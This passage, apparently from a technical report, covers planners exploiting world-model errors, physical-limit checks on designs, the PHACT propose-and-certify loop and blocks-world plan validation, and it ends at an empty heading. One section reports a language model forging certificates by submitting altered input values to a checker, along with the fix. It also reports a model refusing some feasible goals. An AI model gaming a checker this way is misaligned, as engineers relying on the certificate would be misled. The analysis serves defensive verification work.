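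A better model doesn't help when the search is at fault. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and left the rest of the planner unchanged. The planner barely improved, and on one task it got worse.

### Limiting the search

If the model causes the failure, the repairs either keep the planner away from the model's errors or correct those errors. Tian and colleagues compared several of these repairs on Wall, using the same planner and problems for each.

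| Repair | What it requires | Problems solved by the final plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 39% |
| Clip actions to the recorded range | The range of recorded actions | 52% |
| Stop the search early | Separate problems to choose when to stop | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | Training four more prediction networks | 61% |
| Round-trip check | Training one small network | 76% |
| Retrain on corrected positions | Finding and correcting the fault in the data | 82% |

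*Clipping* limits every action to the range in the training data. It takes almost no work and helped on Wall, where many bad plans used oversized actions. On Cube, only 3% of actions were out of range, and clipping left the adversarial rate at 16% and lowered success from 64% to 61%. The bad plans on Cube combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts, so limiting single actions can't exclude them.

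*Penalising disagreement* uses several models that differ in their random starting values. Their predictions tend to agree where the models have plenty of data and to differ where they have little, so the planner adds a penalty for disagreement to each plan's score, where lower is better. Suppose three models predict that one plan will end 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres from the goal, and that another will end 0, 1 and 2 metres away. The second plan has the lower average, 1 metre instead of 2, but its standard deviation is 0.8 metres instead of 0.08. If the penalty is twice the standard deviation, the first plan scores better, at about 2.2 against 2.6. MOReL, a related method, stops an imagined run once the disagreement passes a threshold.

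Models trained on the same faulty records can make the same mistake, and a penalty on their disagreement then misses it. That may be why the penalty fell short on Wall, where every model learned from the same wrong positions. A penalty can also steer a planner away from good actions. *Dream-MPC* reports that a penalty on disagreement lowered the scores of an existing planner, TD-MPC2, in all three groups of tasks. The drop was small in two groups, but in the third the average fell from 761 to 166, almost entirely because of one task in which a humanoid robot reaches for a point. Disagreement was still informative in the same study, where runs of a simulated running dog with more disagreement had much lower returns.

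*Second Thoughts* (2026) describes a method that measures disagreement without training extra models and uses it to decide when to accept the planner's actions while an agent is learning. With this method, average success in precise manipulation was 53%, compared with 32% when the agent accepted every planned action.

Another approach is to *stay near recorded behaviour*, where the model has had data to learn from. Boney and colleagues trained a second network to remove random noise from recorded sequences of states and actions. This network barely changes a familiar sequence but changes an unfamiliar one a lot, so the planner penalizes each plan by the square of the change. On their simulated running robot, the average return of the cross-entropy method rose from 10,955 to 12,967 with the penalty, although results varied by about 3,000 between runs. A planner that follows the slope of the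 predicted return failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it. The drawback is that the penalty also counts against good plans that may be unfamiliar.

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search in a different way. A trained policy controls a robot arm until a monitor detects that it has stopped making progress. A planner then searches for a short correction among variations of the policy's own next actions, varying them only in ways that are common in the recordings. In 3,000 simulated trials, success rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The system rescued 369 trials that would have failed, but it also caused 102 failures in trials that would have succeeded. On a real arm opening a lunchbox, success rose from 40% (of 120 trials) to 60% (of 50 trials).

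Most of that gain came from other parts of the system. When Crosby and colleagues replaced their way of drawing candidates with generic smooth variation, success on four of the tasks fell by 4.7 percentage points, compared with a total gain of 15.7 points. The restriction didn't remove exploitation either. On the one task that got worse, the model predicted that the gripper would grasp a thin wine bottle, but the gripper sometimes knocked it over.

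Shorter horizons give errors fewer steps to build up, which is also the reasoning behind the safe horizon. *Dream-MPC* reports that looking further ahead lowered performance in some tasks, possibly because the model was inaccurate beyond the number of steps it was trained on. But a horizon can be too short. The official Metaworld procedure sets goals 100 steps away for a planner that looks six planning steps ahead. No plan of that length can reach the goal, so the predicted distance at the end of a plan is a poor guide to which plan is best. Jia and colleagues therefore had to build shorter problems before they could make any diagnosis.

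### Correcting the model

Retraining on correct data worked best on Wall, raising success to 82% and cutting the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%, but it was possible only after someone discovered that the recorded positions were wrong. The improvement came from the corrected positions, not the extra training, since the same retraining on the original records reached only 42% success on a set of 50 problems.

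*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting a model by showing people two predicted movements and asking which looks more physically realistic. The wording of the question matters. If one path through a maze reaches the goal in three steps by cutting through a wall and another takes seven steps around it, a person asked which is *better* may pick the first and so reinforce the error.

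The method trains the model on each answer. If the model gives probabilities p and q to the two movements, the method uses p/(p + q) as the predicted chance that the person will pick the first. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a robot stopping at a wall and 0.6 to the robot passing through. The predicted chance that the person picks stopping is then 0.2/0.8, or 25%. If the person picks stopping, training raises that figure by making stopping more probable relative to passing through.

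Each answer carries little information, so training a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match training on 1,000 recorded movements. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and uses comparisons mostly from situations where several copies of the model make different predictions. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons chosen this way raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number from randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2%.

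In these experiments, a program that knew the true rules of each maze supplied the answers instead of a person, so the results don't include human mistakes. The maze results also measure prediction accuracy, not whether plans succeed. A planner could still exploit the 3% of moves that the repaired model gets wrong.

### The round-trip check

The failing plans on Wall had believable predicted futures, but their actions would not produce those futures. Tian and colleagues test for this mismatch with a *round-trip check*. They trained a small network on recorded data to estimate the action that led from one state to the next, which is the reverse of what a world model does. The planner predicts the states that a plan will lead to, as usual. The small network then estimates the actions from those predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty if they differ from the planned actions.

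Suppose a robot has to move 4 centimetres and moves 1 centimetre per unit of action. Plan A has five actions of 3 units each, so it would move the robot 15 centimetres, but the model is wrong about such large actions and predicts exactly 4. Plan B has actions of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 units, so it would move the robot the required 4 centimetres, but the model predicts 3.8.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
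| Sum of planned actions | 15 | 4 |
| Predicted movement | 4.0 cm | 3.8 cm |
| Predicted cost (distance from the goal) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sum read back from the predicted states | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Squared mismatch | 121 | 0.04 |
| Predicted cost + 0.01 × squared mismatch | 1.21 | 0.20 |

The planner picks A and overshoots by 11 centimetres without the check, but picks B when the check is added. For this to happen, the bad plan's penalty must exceed the good plan's by more than the bad plan's false advantage in predicted cost, which is 0.2 here. The penalty can do this without identifying every bad plan.

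The check compares sums because these world models predict only one state for every five actions. Many five-action sequences lead from one predicted state to the next, so the individual actions can't be recovered from the states. In a test on another two-room task, the small network recovered the sum almost perfectly, but its estimates of single actions were no better than guessing their average. On Wall, comparing single actions raised success to 64%, while comparing sums raised it to 76%.

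The small network took 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and 15 for Cube, and it increased planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%. On Wall, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was reflected in their true costs. Without the check, this share was 85% at iteration 10 but 44% at iteration 20, so by then the planner was choosing mostly based on the model's errors. With the check, it was still 80% at iteration 20.

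The check can only catch plans whose actions don't match their predicted movements. If a model predicts that a robot will roll through a wall at its normal speed, the small network may recover exactly the planned actions from that movement, and the penalty will be close to zero. The method is also better suited to tasks in which the effects of actions add up. On Reacher, which involves turning the joints of an arm, it raised success only from 37% to 41%.

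*Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) applies the same idea to models that generate a robot's actions and an imagined future together. It compares arm movements by their average difference and gripper commands by whether they match.

### Planners that need no repair

The full results for the thirteen combinations show why testing should come before repair. LeWM and JEPA-WM are the other two world models, and CEM is the cross-entropy method.

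| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Solved without the check | Solved with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
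| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check raised success in all seven combinations with a rate of 14% or more. In the other six, it raised success once and lowered it five times, in one case from 67% to 52%. A penalty can steer the planner away from good plans even when it corrects no errors.

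Other studies have also found planners that benefit from more search. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), both a wider search and more frequent replanning raised the success rate, with no change to how the planner scored its plans. On PushT, replanning raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.1% when each search was small. Part of this benefit may come from the extra search. A single plan given as much total search as a series of replans succeeded in 70 of 144 trials, compared with 52 for replanning.

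The small gaps between predicted and actual returns in *Dream-MPC* are weaker counter-evidence than they seem, because its planner searches far less than the cross-entropy search on Wall. It starts from a trained policy, considers five candidates and adjusts each once. The search on Wall evaluates 9,000 candidates, so it has far more chances to find an error in the model. The *Dream-MPC* result suggests that a light search near a good policy can be safe, but a heavier search with the same model might not be.

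### What the test needs, and what a wrong simulator does to it

Executing the plans takes more work than saving them. Fifty problems with 30 saved plans each make 1,500 runs, and each run has to begin from the same starting state as the search that produced its plan. This is routine in a simulator, but on a real robot it would take 25 hours at one minute per run, including the reset. Executing only the plans from iterations 10, 20 and 30 would cut this to two and a half hours, but could miss a peak between them. If the plan is a design for a bridge or a machine, each run would mean building it, so in practice the test has to use a simulator.

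Tian et al. and Jia et al. executed all their plans in simulators, so their results measure how much a world model differs from a simulator. The results apply to real robots only to the extent that the simulator accurately simulates what the plans do.

Testing in an inaccurate simulator can hide the failure. A world model trained on simulated data may share the simulator's errors, and a plan that exploits a shared error will succeed in the test but fail in reality. In the extreme case, the planner uses the simulator itself as its world model, as the agents in RoboBuilder did. Running its plans in the same simulator then largely repeats the predictions, so the adversarial rate will be close to zero even if the plans fail in reality. Testing such a planner requires real trials or an independent simulator.

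A simulator can also reject a plan that works. If a faulty contact calculation makes a simulated can fly out of a basket, the plan will fail the test, and the planner may then appear to need a repair that would make it worse.

A few real trials can reveal either mistake. Suppose a planner's final plans solve 45 of 50 problems in the simulator but only 20 of the same 50 on the robot. Then the simulator either omits something these plans depend on or models it incorrectly, and a low adversarial rate measured there is not evidence that the planner is sound.

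## Checking a design against physical limits

An engineer can often reject an impossible design with a page of arithmetic, before anyone simulates or builds it. The work has five steps:

1. Draw a boundary around the system.
2. List what enters, what leaves and what the system stores.
3. Check that the units agree.
4. Check that the design conserves mass, energy and momentum.
5. Compare the design with the *physical limit* that applies, meaning a value that no design can exceed under stated conditions.

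If the inputs are right, a failure at step 4 or 5 makes the verdict "impossible". A failure at step 3 usually means the calculation contains a mistake, so the verdict stays "unknown" until someone corrects it. The verdict also stays "unknown" if the design passes all five steps.

### The boundary and the units

Engineers call the region inside the boundary a *control volume*. BCcampus' *The First Law of Thermodynamics for a Control Volume* shows it as a dashed rectangle around a device with one inlet and one outlet. Mass crosses the boundary at these two openings, and energy can also cross as heat or work.

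An incomplete list of energy sources can cause a false rejection. A drone with no battery and no fuel appears to create energy if the list covers only the drone's parts. A student team at the National University of Singapore flew such a quadcopter for 4 hours and 25 minutes, according to NUS's *Solar-powered drone flies past four-hour mark in endurance milestone* (2026). Solar cells drove the motors directly, so adding sunlight to the list accounts for the energy the drone used. The flight ended when the light faded.

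The terms of a sum must all have the same units, and some compilers check this. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) gives the example of a line of code that subtracts mass times acceleration from a force. Both terms are in kg·m/s², so the compiler accepts it. If the programmer writes velocity instead of acceleration, the second term is in kg·m/s, and the compiler rejects the program before it runs.

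Language models also make mistakes with dimensions, and weaker models gain most from a check. *AI Buckingham* (2026) tested a checker that compared the dimensions a model had assigned to physical quantities with reference records, after which the model could revise its answer. The success rate rose by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 15 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2 for GPT-5 mini. The checker also made mistakes. In a problem about sand grains, every first assignment was correct, but six trials still failed consistency tests on the checker's corrections and the records it cited.

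A unit check cannot detect a wrong or missing factor that has no units. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 language models on calculations that hospital physicists do, including how much radiation a machine should deliver. Some of these calculations need a correction for distance, ((100 + d)/100)², where 100 and d are both in centimetres, so the correction has no units. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left it out of 19 of the 20 calculations that needed it. In one published example, leaving it out changes the answer by 3%, and the units still agree.

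### Conservation of mass, energy and momentum

For each of these quantities, the amount that enters must equal the amount that leaves plus any increase in the amount stored. A process that makes 12 kilograms of water from 1 kilogram of hydrogen and 8 of oxygen fails the mass check, because only 9 kilograms went in.

An energy check covers rates as well as totals. Suppose a design calls for an electric shower that draws 2 kilowatts and heats 10 litres of water a minute from 15 to 55 °C. Heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,190 joules, so this flow needs about 28 kilowatts. The shower can't work unless the design includes another source for the remaining 26 kilowatts, such as a gas burner or a tank of preheated water.

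The momentum check catches impossible designs even when they have plenty of energy. A sealed box with a fan and a large battery inside will not rise, however fast the fan spins, because the air the fan pushes down also pushes down on the box's floor. A machine heavier than air can hover freely only by pushing air, or something else, down across its boundary.

A failed conservation check should veto a design, whatever its other merits. In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026) grade language models' solutions to engineering problems in eight stages of 10 points each. A dimensional inconsistency loses all 10 points for its stage. But their final check for impossible results, such as a broken conservation law, only multiplies the overall mark by 0.9, in addition to caps on some stages. That may be a fair way to mark a long solution with one slip in it, but a design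 for a machine that creates energy should get no partial credit, because the machine cannot work.

### Limits that apply to every design

Conservation of energy alone would allow an engine to turn all of its heat into work. The second law of thermodynamics sets a tighter limit, the Carnot efficiency, which is 1 − T_cold/T_hot. An engine's efficiency is one minus the share of its heat that it gives off, and the textbook publisher OpenStax explains that this share equals T_cold/T_hot in a perfect engine.

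| Design | Limit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Heat engine | Efficiency ≤ 1 − T_cold/T_hot | Runs in cycles between two temperatures, in kelvin |
| Refrigerator | Heat removed ÷ work ≤ T_cold/(T_hot − T_cold) | Same as above |
| Wind turbine (the Betz limit) | Power ≤ 0.593 × ½ρAu³ | Open flow, with no duct |
| Hovering rotor | Power ≥ F^1.5/√(2ρA) | Open rotor in still air, away from the ground |
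| Steel beam on two supports, loaded in the middle | Load ≤ 4M/L | Steady load, small deflections, steel that does not harden as it yields |

Here ρ is the air density, A is the area the blades sweep, u is the wind speed and F is the thrust. L is the beam's length between its supports, and M is the bending moment at which its whole cross-section yields.

A checker has to confirm that a formula's conditions hold before applying it. For a heat source at 150 °C and surroundings at 20 °C, the Carnot limit, calculated with temperatures in kelvin, is 1 − 293/423, or 31%. Using the Celsius figures gives 87%, and a unit check won't catch the mistake because the units cancel either way.

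The Betz limit assumes a rotor without a duct, a condition that is easier to overlook. A turbine takes energy from the wind by slowing it, but if it slows the air too much, less air passes through. When the wind has lost a fraction *a* of its speed by the time it reaches the rotor, the turbine captures a share 4a(1 − a)² of the wind's power. In the derivation from Michigan Tech, this share peaks at 16/27, or 59.3%, when a = 1/3. A duct that widens behind the rotor draws in extra air, so the turbine can exceed the limit calculated for its rotor area.

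The hover limit follows from the three conservation laws. A rotor holds a machine up by pushing air down. Let v be the speed of the air as it passes through the rotor and w its final speed in the wake below.

- Mass: each second, an amount of air m = ρAv passes through the rotor.
- Momentum: the thrust equals the momentum given to that air each second, so F = mw.
- Energy: the rotor's power equals the kinetic energy given to the air each second, so Fv = ½mw².

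Putting the second equation into the third gives w = 2v. The thrust is then 2ρAv², so v = √(F/(2ρA)) and the power Fv is F^1.5/√(2ρA). Embry-Riddle's university textbook chapter *Helicopters* describes this as the lowest power that can produce a given thrust. The derivation leaves out friction and assumes that the air moves at the same speed across the whole rotor, which the course notes *Momentum Theory* describe as the most favourable case. Real rotors need more power. The ideal power divided by the actual power, called the *figure of merit*, is 0.65 to 0.75 for a good helicopter rotor.

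Embry-Riddle applies the formula to two historical machines. Leonardo da Vinci drew a large screw that several people would turn to lift themselves. The machine would need at least 4.6 kilowatts if it had a diameter of 5 metres and a total weight of only 1,000 newtons. Four people can briefly produce about 1 kilowatt, so they could not lift themselves with it, however well it was built.

Paul Cornu's twin-rotor helicopter of 1907 needed at least 14.7 horsepower and had a 24-horsepower engine, so the physical limit does not rule it out. But its crude rotors were at best 50% efficient, which raises the requirement to about 30 horsepower, and its slipping belt drive raises it to about 40. Embry-Riddle concludes that the machine probably never achieved sustained flight. This conclusion is weaker than the one about Leonardo's screw because it depends on estimates of the losses.

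Passing the test reveals little about a particular rotor. The formula doesn't account for the blades, so it can't show whether a rotor built for a 5-ton helicopter could lift 100 tons. It would still give a power for that load, but *Momentum Theory* points out that the blades would stall before they could lift it.

### A drone that cannot hover for two hours

Suppose an agent designs a drone with a mass of 5 kilograms, including a 1-kilogram battery that stores 250 watt-hours. Its rotors sweep 0.5 square metres in total. The specification calls for two hours of hovering in still, open air at sea level.

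The boundary goes around the drone. Air passes through the rotors, no energy comes in, and the battery holds 250 watt-hours.

The formula takes thrust in newtons, which is 5 × 9.81, or 49. Using the mass, 5, instead would give a power of 10 watts and a flight time of about 25 hours. A unit check catches this error because kilograms are not a unit of force.

With an air density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre, the air must pass through the rotors at √(49/(2 × 1.225 × 0.5)), or 6.3 metres per second. The ideal power is 49 × 6.3, or about 310 watts. The battery can supply that for 250/310 hours, or 48 minutes. Two hours would take about 620 watt-hours.

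Every assumption in this calculation favours the design. It assumes perfect rotors, motors and wiring, and a battery that the drone can drain completely. With a rotor figure of merit of 0.7 and no other losses, the flight would last 34 minutes. Air at −30 °C, which is about 18% denser, would add only about four minutes to the ideal flight.

The same formula shows how far each assumption would have to change before a perfect machine could hover for two hours.

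| Change, with the rest as specified | As specified | Needed for two hours |
|---|---|---|
| A better battery of the same mass | 250 Wh/kg | 621 Wh/kg |
| Larger rotors | 0.5 m² | 3.1 m² |
| A lighter drone with the same battery | 5 kg | 2.7 kg |
| More battery within the same 5 kg | 1 kg | 2.5 kg |
| More battery on top of the other 4 kg | 1 kg | No amount is enough |

The last row is surprising. A bigger battery stores more energy but also makes the drone heavier, and the power it needs rises faster than its mass. The longest flight, 104 minutes, comes from a battery twice as heavy as everything else, here 8 kilograms. Beyond that, each added kilogram shortens the flight. This one calculation therefore rules out every battery mass at 250 watt-hours per kilogram.

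Drones have hovered for much longer, so an agent that relied on precedent could easily accept this design. In February 2026, DroneXL (2026) reported that Luke Maximo Bell, an engineer in South Africa, had flown a quadcopter for 3 hours and 31 minutes on one charge, though without official witnesses. Guinness World Records' *Longest duration flight of an electrically powered prototype multirotor/drone* lists the official record for electric multirotors of 5 to 20 kilograms as 3 hours and 12 minutes, set in July 2025.

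Bell's drone had different specifications. According to New Atlas' *World’s most efficient RC drone flies 3.5 hours on a single charge*, it used 40-inch propellers, cells that stored about 320 watt-hours per kilogram, and an average of around 400 watts to hover. Four such propellers sweep about 3.2 square metres. The 3.5-hour flight must have used about 1,400 watt-hours, which takes 4.4 kilograms of these cells. The 5-kilogram drone would fly for 62 minutes if it used Bell's cells but kept its own propellers. With only the propellers changed, and assuming they added no mass, it would fly for just over two hours if they were perfect, or 86 minutes at a figure of merit of 0.7.

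A different energy store would also change the result. A hydrogen-powered multirotor flew 189 kilometres in 4 hours and 18 minutes, according to Beihang University's *"Tianmushan-1" drone sets new Guinness record for longest flight distance* (2025).

The hover limit also assumes still, open air. Wind brings more air through the rotors, which lowers the power they need. DroneXL reports that Bell's drone was more efficient in a light headwind than in calm air, and that slow forward flight cut its power from about 400 watts to as little as 250. A drone holding its position in a breeze is flying forward through the air, so the hover limit doesn't apply to it. Rotors also need less power within about one rotor diameter of the ground. A duct that keeps the wake from narrowing would lower the ideal power to 220 watts, allowing 68 minutes of flight, and a duct that widens would lower it further.

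A checker should therefore return the verdict "impossible as specified", along with the shortfall (621 watt-hours needed, 250 available) and the conditions it assumed, so that the designer knows what to change.

### Letting a language model propose and fixed code certify

An agent could do this arithmetic itself. The top four models in Nusrat's study each answered at least 99.3% of the calculations correctly. The best models are less reliable at checking calculations than at doing them. Claude Opus 5.5 applied the distance correction in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted 6 of 20 finished results that omitted it. Yang and Wang also found that models accepted beams and spinning disks that exceeded their known limits.

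*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) describes PHACT (Physics-Anchored Certification), a system released in June 2026. A language model proposes a complete design, and a program with no machine learning in it calculates whether the design meets the goal. If it does, the program certifies it. If not, the program reports which requirement failed and by how much, and the model tries again.

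One of the five fields they covered is electronic filters. A simple filter with resistance R and capacitance C has a cutoff frequency of 1/(2πRC). Suppose the goal is a cutoff of 1,000 hertz with a capacitor of 100 nanofarads, and the model proposes 1,000 ohms. The program calculates a cutoff of 1,592 hertz, rejects the design and suggests 1,592 ohms. The model resubmits with that value, and the program certifies the design.

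The loop can end in one of three verdicts. "Certified" means that the design satisfies the equations. "Impossible" means that several distinct attempts have failed for the same physical reason. "Unknown" means that the goal is outside what the program can calculate.

Vyas and Stoev wrote ten feasible and five impossible goals in each field. The other four fields were drone rotors, DNA strands, pairs of orbiting stars or black holes, and drug particles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash met 26 of the 50 feasible goals on its own and 44 with PHACT. Of the six misses with PHACT, two were timeouts, three were runs in which the model stopped without a verdict, and one was a goal the system wrongly called impossible.

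On its own, the model also answered 7 of the 25 impossible goals with a design that the program accepted when Vyas and Stoev tested it afterwards. The seven included all five astrophysics goals. The instructions were part of the problem, because they did not allow the model to decline. When Vyas and Stoev told it that it could answer "impossible", the number fell from seven to two, but the model also refused four feasible goals.

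The comparison on feasible goals does not show how much checking alone helps, because the model got corrections and further attempts only with PHACT. Some goals did not require the language model. A short program that directly solved the equations met all 14 filter and astrophysics targets that Vyas and Stoev gave it. In those fields, the model's contribution is to turn a request in ordinary language into numbers.

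### How a model can forge a certificate

A program can accept a design for a goal that has no solution if it checks the wrong thing. One of the astrophysics goals gives two orbiting bodies with fixed masses of 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun, and asks the system to verify that their *chirp mass* is 50. The chirp mass is a combination of the two masses that governs how quickly their gravitational waves rise in pitch:

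chirp mass = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5).

Two bodies with masses of 36 and 29 have a chirp mass of 28.1, so the claim that it is 50 is false. In the first version of the checker, the model sent in two masses and a claimed chirp mass, and the program tested whether they agreed. A model could therefore send in two masses of 57.4 with a chirp mass of 50 and get a certificate, because those figures agree, even though they describe a different pair of bodies. The program never received the instruction not to change the masses, which appeared only in the model's prompt.

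The fix is to let the model supply only the values that the goal does not specify. The program reads the specified values from a record that the model cannot change, and it calculates the quantity under test itself. For the goal above, the program reads 36 and 29 from the record and calculates 28.1, and the model has no way to enter 50 instead. In a design goal such as the filter, the model still chooses the resistance because the goal does not specify it.

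Vyas and Stoev compared the two versions on impossible goals. *Temperature* controls randomness, and at 0 the model always picks its most probable next word.

| Test | Forged when the model supplies the value | Forged when the program computes it from fixed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Three astrophysics goals, five runs each, temperature 0 | 10 of 15 | Not reported |
| The same goals, temperature 1 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
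| The same goals, temperature 0, with a bug added to the program | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All 25 impossible goals, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| All 25 impossible goals, Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The repaired version produced no forged certificates in 80 trials. That result alone is modest evidence, since a true forgery rate of 3% would produce none in 80 independent trials about one time in eleven. The program's design is stronger evidence because it gives the model no way to submit the value. The trials mainly test whether the code implements that design correctly.

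The forgery rates in the middle column are rough. Vyas and Stoev found that repeated runs at temperature 0 could be identical, so 15 runs on three goals may give little more information than three runs would. The results show that forgery happens readily on goals of this kind, but not how often it would happen on others.

The model sometimes stopped without reaching a verdict, so a run without a forged certificate is not always a correct refusal. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, forged nothing in 25 trials even with the vulnerable version, because it never reached a verdict. Anyone who adopts such a system should count certificates, refusals and stalled runs separately.

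### How much the verdicts are worth

PHACT's two main verdicts are a certificate and "impossible". PHACT bases a certificate on a calculation for the design in question. When the model is free to choose the design, PHACT bases "impossible" on a few failed attempts, which are weaker evidence than a limit that applies to every design.

Failed attempts don't prove that a goal is impossible. Suppose the drone must hover for 100 minutes, and the model can choose the battery while everything else stays at 4 kilograms. It tries batteries of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms, which last 48, 74 and 88 minutes on ideal rotors. If it stopped there and called the goal impossible, it would be wrong, because a 6-kilogram battery would last just over 102 minutes. A two-hour goal is impossible with any battery, because the maximum hover time is 104 minutes. A checker should therefore report "impossible" only if it can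 identify such a limit, or if the goal leaves nothing to choose, as with the two fixed masses. If it has only a series of failed attempts, it should report "unknown".

The protection against forgery also depends on who records the fixed quantities. If a language model fills in the record from a user's request, it can misread 36 as 63, for example, and the program will then certify a correct calculation about the wrong system. A person or a separate program should compare the record with the request before the loop starts.

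As Vyas and Stoev acknowledge, a certificate covers only the equations in the program. Like any proof about a model, it doesn't show that the model matches the real object. For example, a drug formulation can satisfy the standard theory of how particles repel each other and still clump in the laboratory, because the theory omits forces from the surrounding water.

The equations in the code can also be wrong. Nusrat wrote two versions of each solver, and they agreed almost perfectly on 60,000 problems. But both followed the same written specification, and Nusrat later found two points where the radiation shielding problems departed from the official report or left something unspecified. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) describes a similar weakness in AI agents that built simulations from a written guide. Whether the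 agents noticed a planted error depended on whether the guide contradicted itself, not on how serious the error was. Comparison with an independently built model exposed unnoticed errors in the guide.

The risk is greater if a language model writes the checking code. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, asked models to write 220 physics simulations and to repair any that failed to run. Depending on the model, 39% or 40% of the 220 then ran but departed too far from the intended physics. When the models instead received a list of differences between the equations in their code and the intended ones, the share fell to 28–31%. That is still far too high for code that issues certificates, so someone should compare each equation with its published source and run the program on examples with known answers. Vyas and Stoev tested their program on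 published values, including the chirp mass of the first pair of black holes detected through gravitational waves.

Vyas and Stoev wrote both the goals used to test PHACT and the programs that decide which of them are feasible, and they caution that their rates are not a measurement against an outside standard. No independent group has supplied the goals for a test. Both researchers work for Heysuvi Labs, which paid for the study and offers a product based on it. They have published the programs, goals and recorded outputs, so others can rerun the calculations and add their own goals. A more demanding test would use goals from engineers who had never seen the programs, including feasible goals close to a limit, where a few failed attempts are most likely to be mistaken for proof that the goal is impossible.

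## Checking each step of a plan

A plan can stay within every physical limit and still fail because its steps are in the wrong order. For example, a robot arm strong enough to lift two blocks still can't pick up the lower one while the upper one sits on it.

A plan is *valid* if the preconditions of every action hold when the agent takes it and the state after the last action meets the goal. A *plan validator* is a program that checks this by applying the action rules one step at a time. Katz and colleagues call a planner *sound* if every plan it returns is guaranteed to be valid. Language models don't provide this guarantee, so their plans need a validator. The code for a sound planner can still have bugs, so Katz and colleagues recommend validating its plans too.

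### A short plan, step by step

In the blocks world, a standard test problem, a robot with one hand moves blocks between a table and towers. A block is *clear* if nothing is on it and the hand isn't holding it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules for the robot's four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
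|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear and on the table; hand empty | Hand holds X; X no longer clear or on the table; hand no longer empty |
| Put down X | Hand holds X | X is clear and on the table; hand empty, no longer holds X |
| Stack X on Y | Hand holds X; Y is clear | X is clear and on Y; Y no longer clear; hand empty, no longer holds X |
| Unstack X from Y | X is clear and on Y; hand empty | Hand holds X; Y is clear; X no longer clear or on Y; hand no longer empty |

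Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is to put A on B. A planner returns four steps, and the validator checks them one by one.

| Step | Preconditions to check | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1. Unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty: all hold | Hand holds C; A and B on the table and clear |
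| 2. Put down C | Hand holds C: holds | A, B and C on the table and clear; hand empty |
| 3. Pick up A | A clear, A on the table, hand empty: all hold | Hand holds A; B and C on the table and clear |
| 4. Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B clear: both hold | A on B; B and C on the table; A and C clear; hand empty |

The final state has A on B, so the plan is valid. Without step 2, the validator would reject the plan at "pick up A", because the hand would still be holding C. VAL, the validator in that study, reports the first step that fails and its unmet preconditions.

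### How a missing effect fools the validator

*FixMyPlan* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, 2025) points out that someone writing these rules could easily leave out what unstacking does to the hand. If the rule omits "hand no longer empty", the three-step plan without "put down C" passes.

| Step | State according to the faulty rules | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | Hand holds C; hand empty | Holds C |
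| 2. Pick up A | Hand holds A and C | Cannot grip A, because its hand is full |
| 3. Stack A on B | A on B; hand holds C; hand empty | Never gets this far |

The validator accepts the plan because it uses the planner's rules. Running it again, or writing a second validator for the same rules, would give the same result. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will choose these three steps over the four that work, which is model exploitation in a world model made of written rules.

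In the system described in *LODGE* (Kienle, Alt and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the action rules as well as the plans. With GPT-4.1-mini, the system solved 20 of 21 delivery tasks when the model planned alone, but only 15 when the model also saw plans that a conventional planner had found using the same rules. Kienle and colleagues suggest that the conventional planner can exploit flaws in the rules that a language model does not. The evidence is weak, because when the model was also given a description of the domain, the system solved 11 tasks with the model planning alone and 12 with the conventional planner's plans.

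Faulty rules can also cause a feasible task to be rejected. Bachner and Gamliel (2025), in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, deleted the action that starts a microwave from a robot's rules and asked a planner for hot soup. The planner reported that the problem was unsolvable, although the soup could still have been heated in the kitchen. A language model that examined the rules found the missing action, but this was a single case.

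### Finding the fault in the rules

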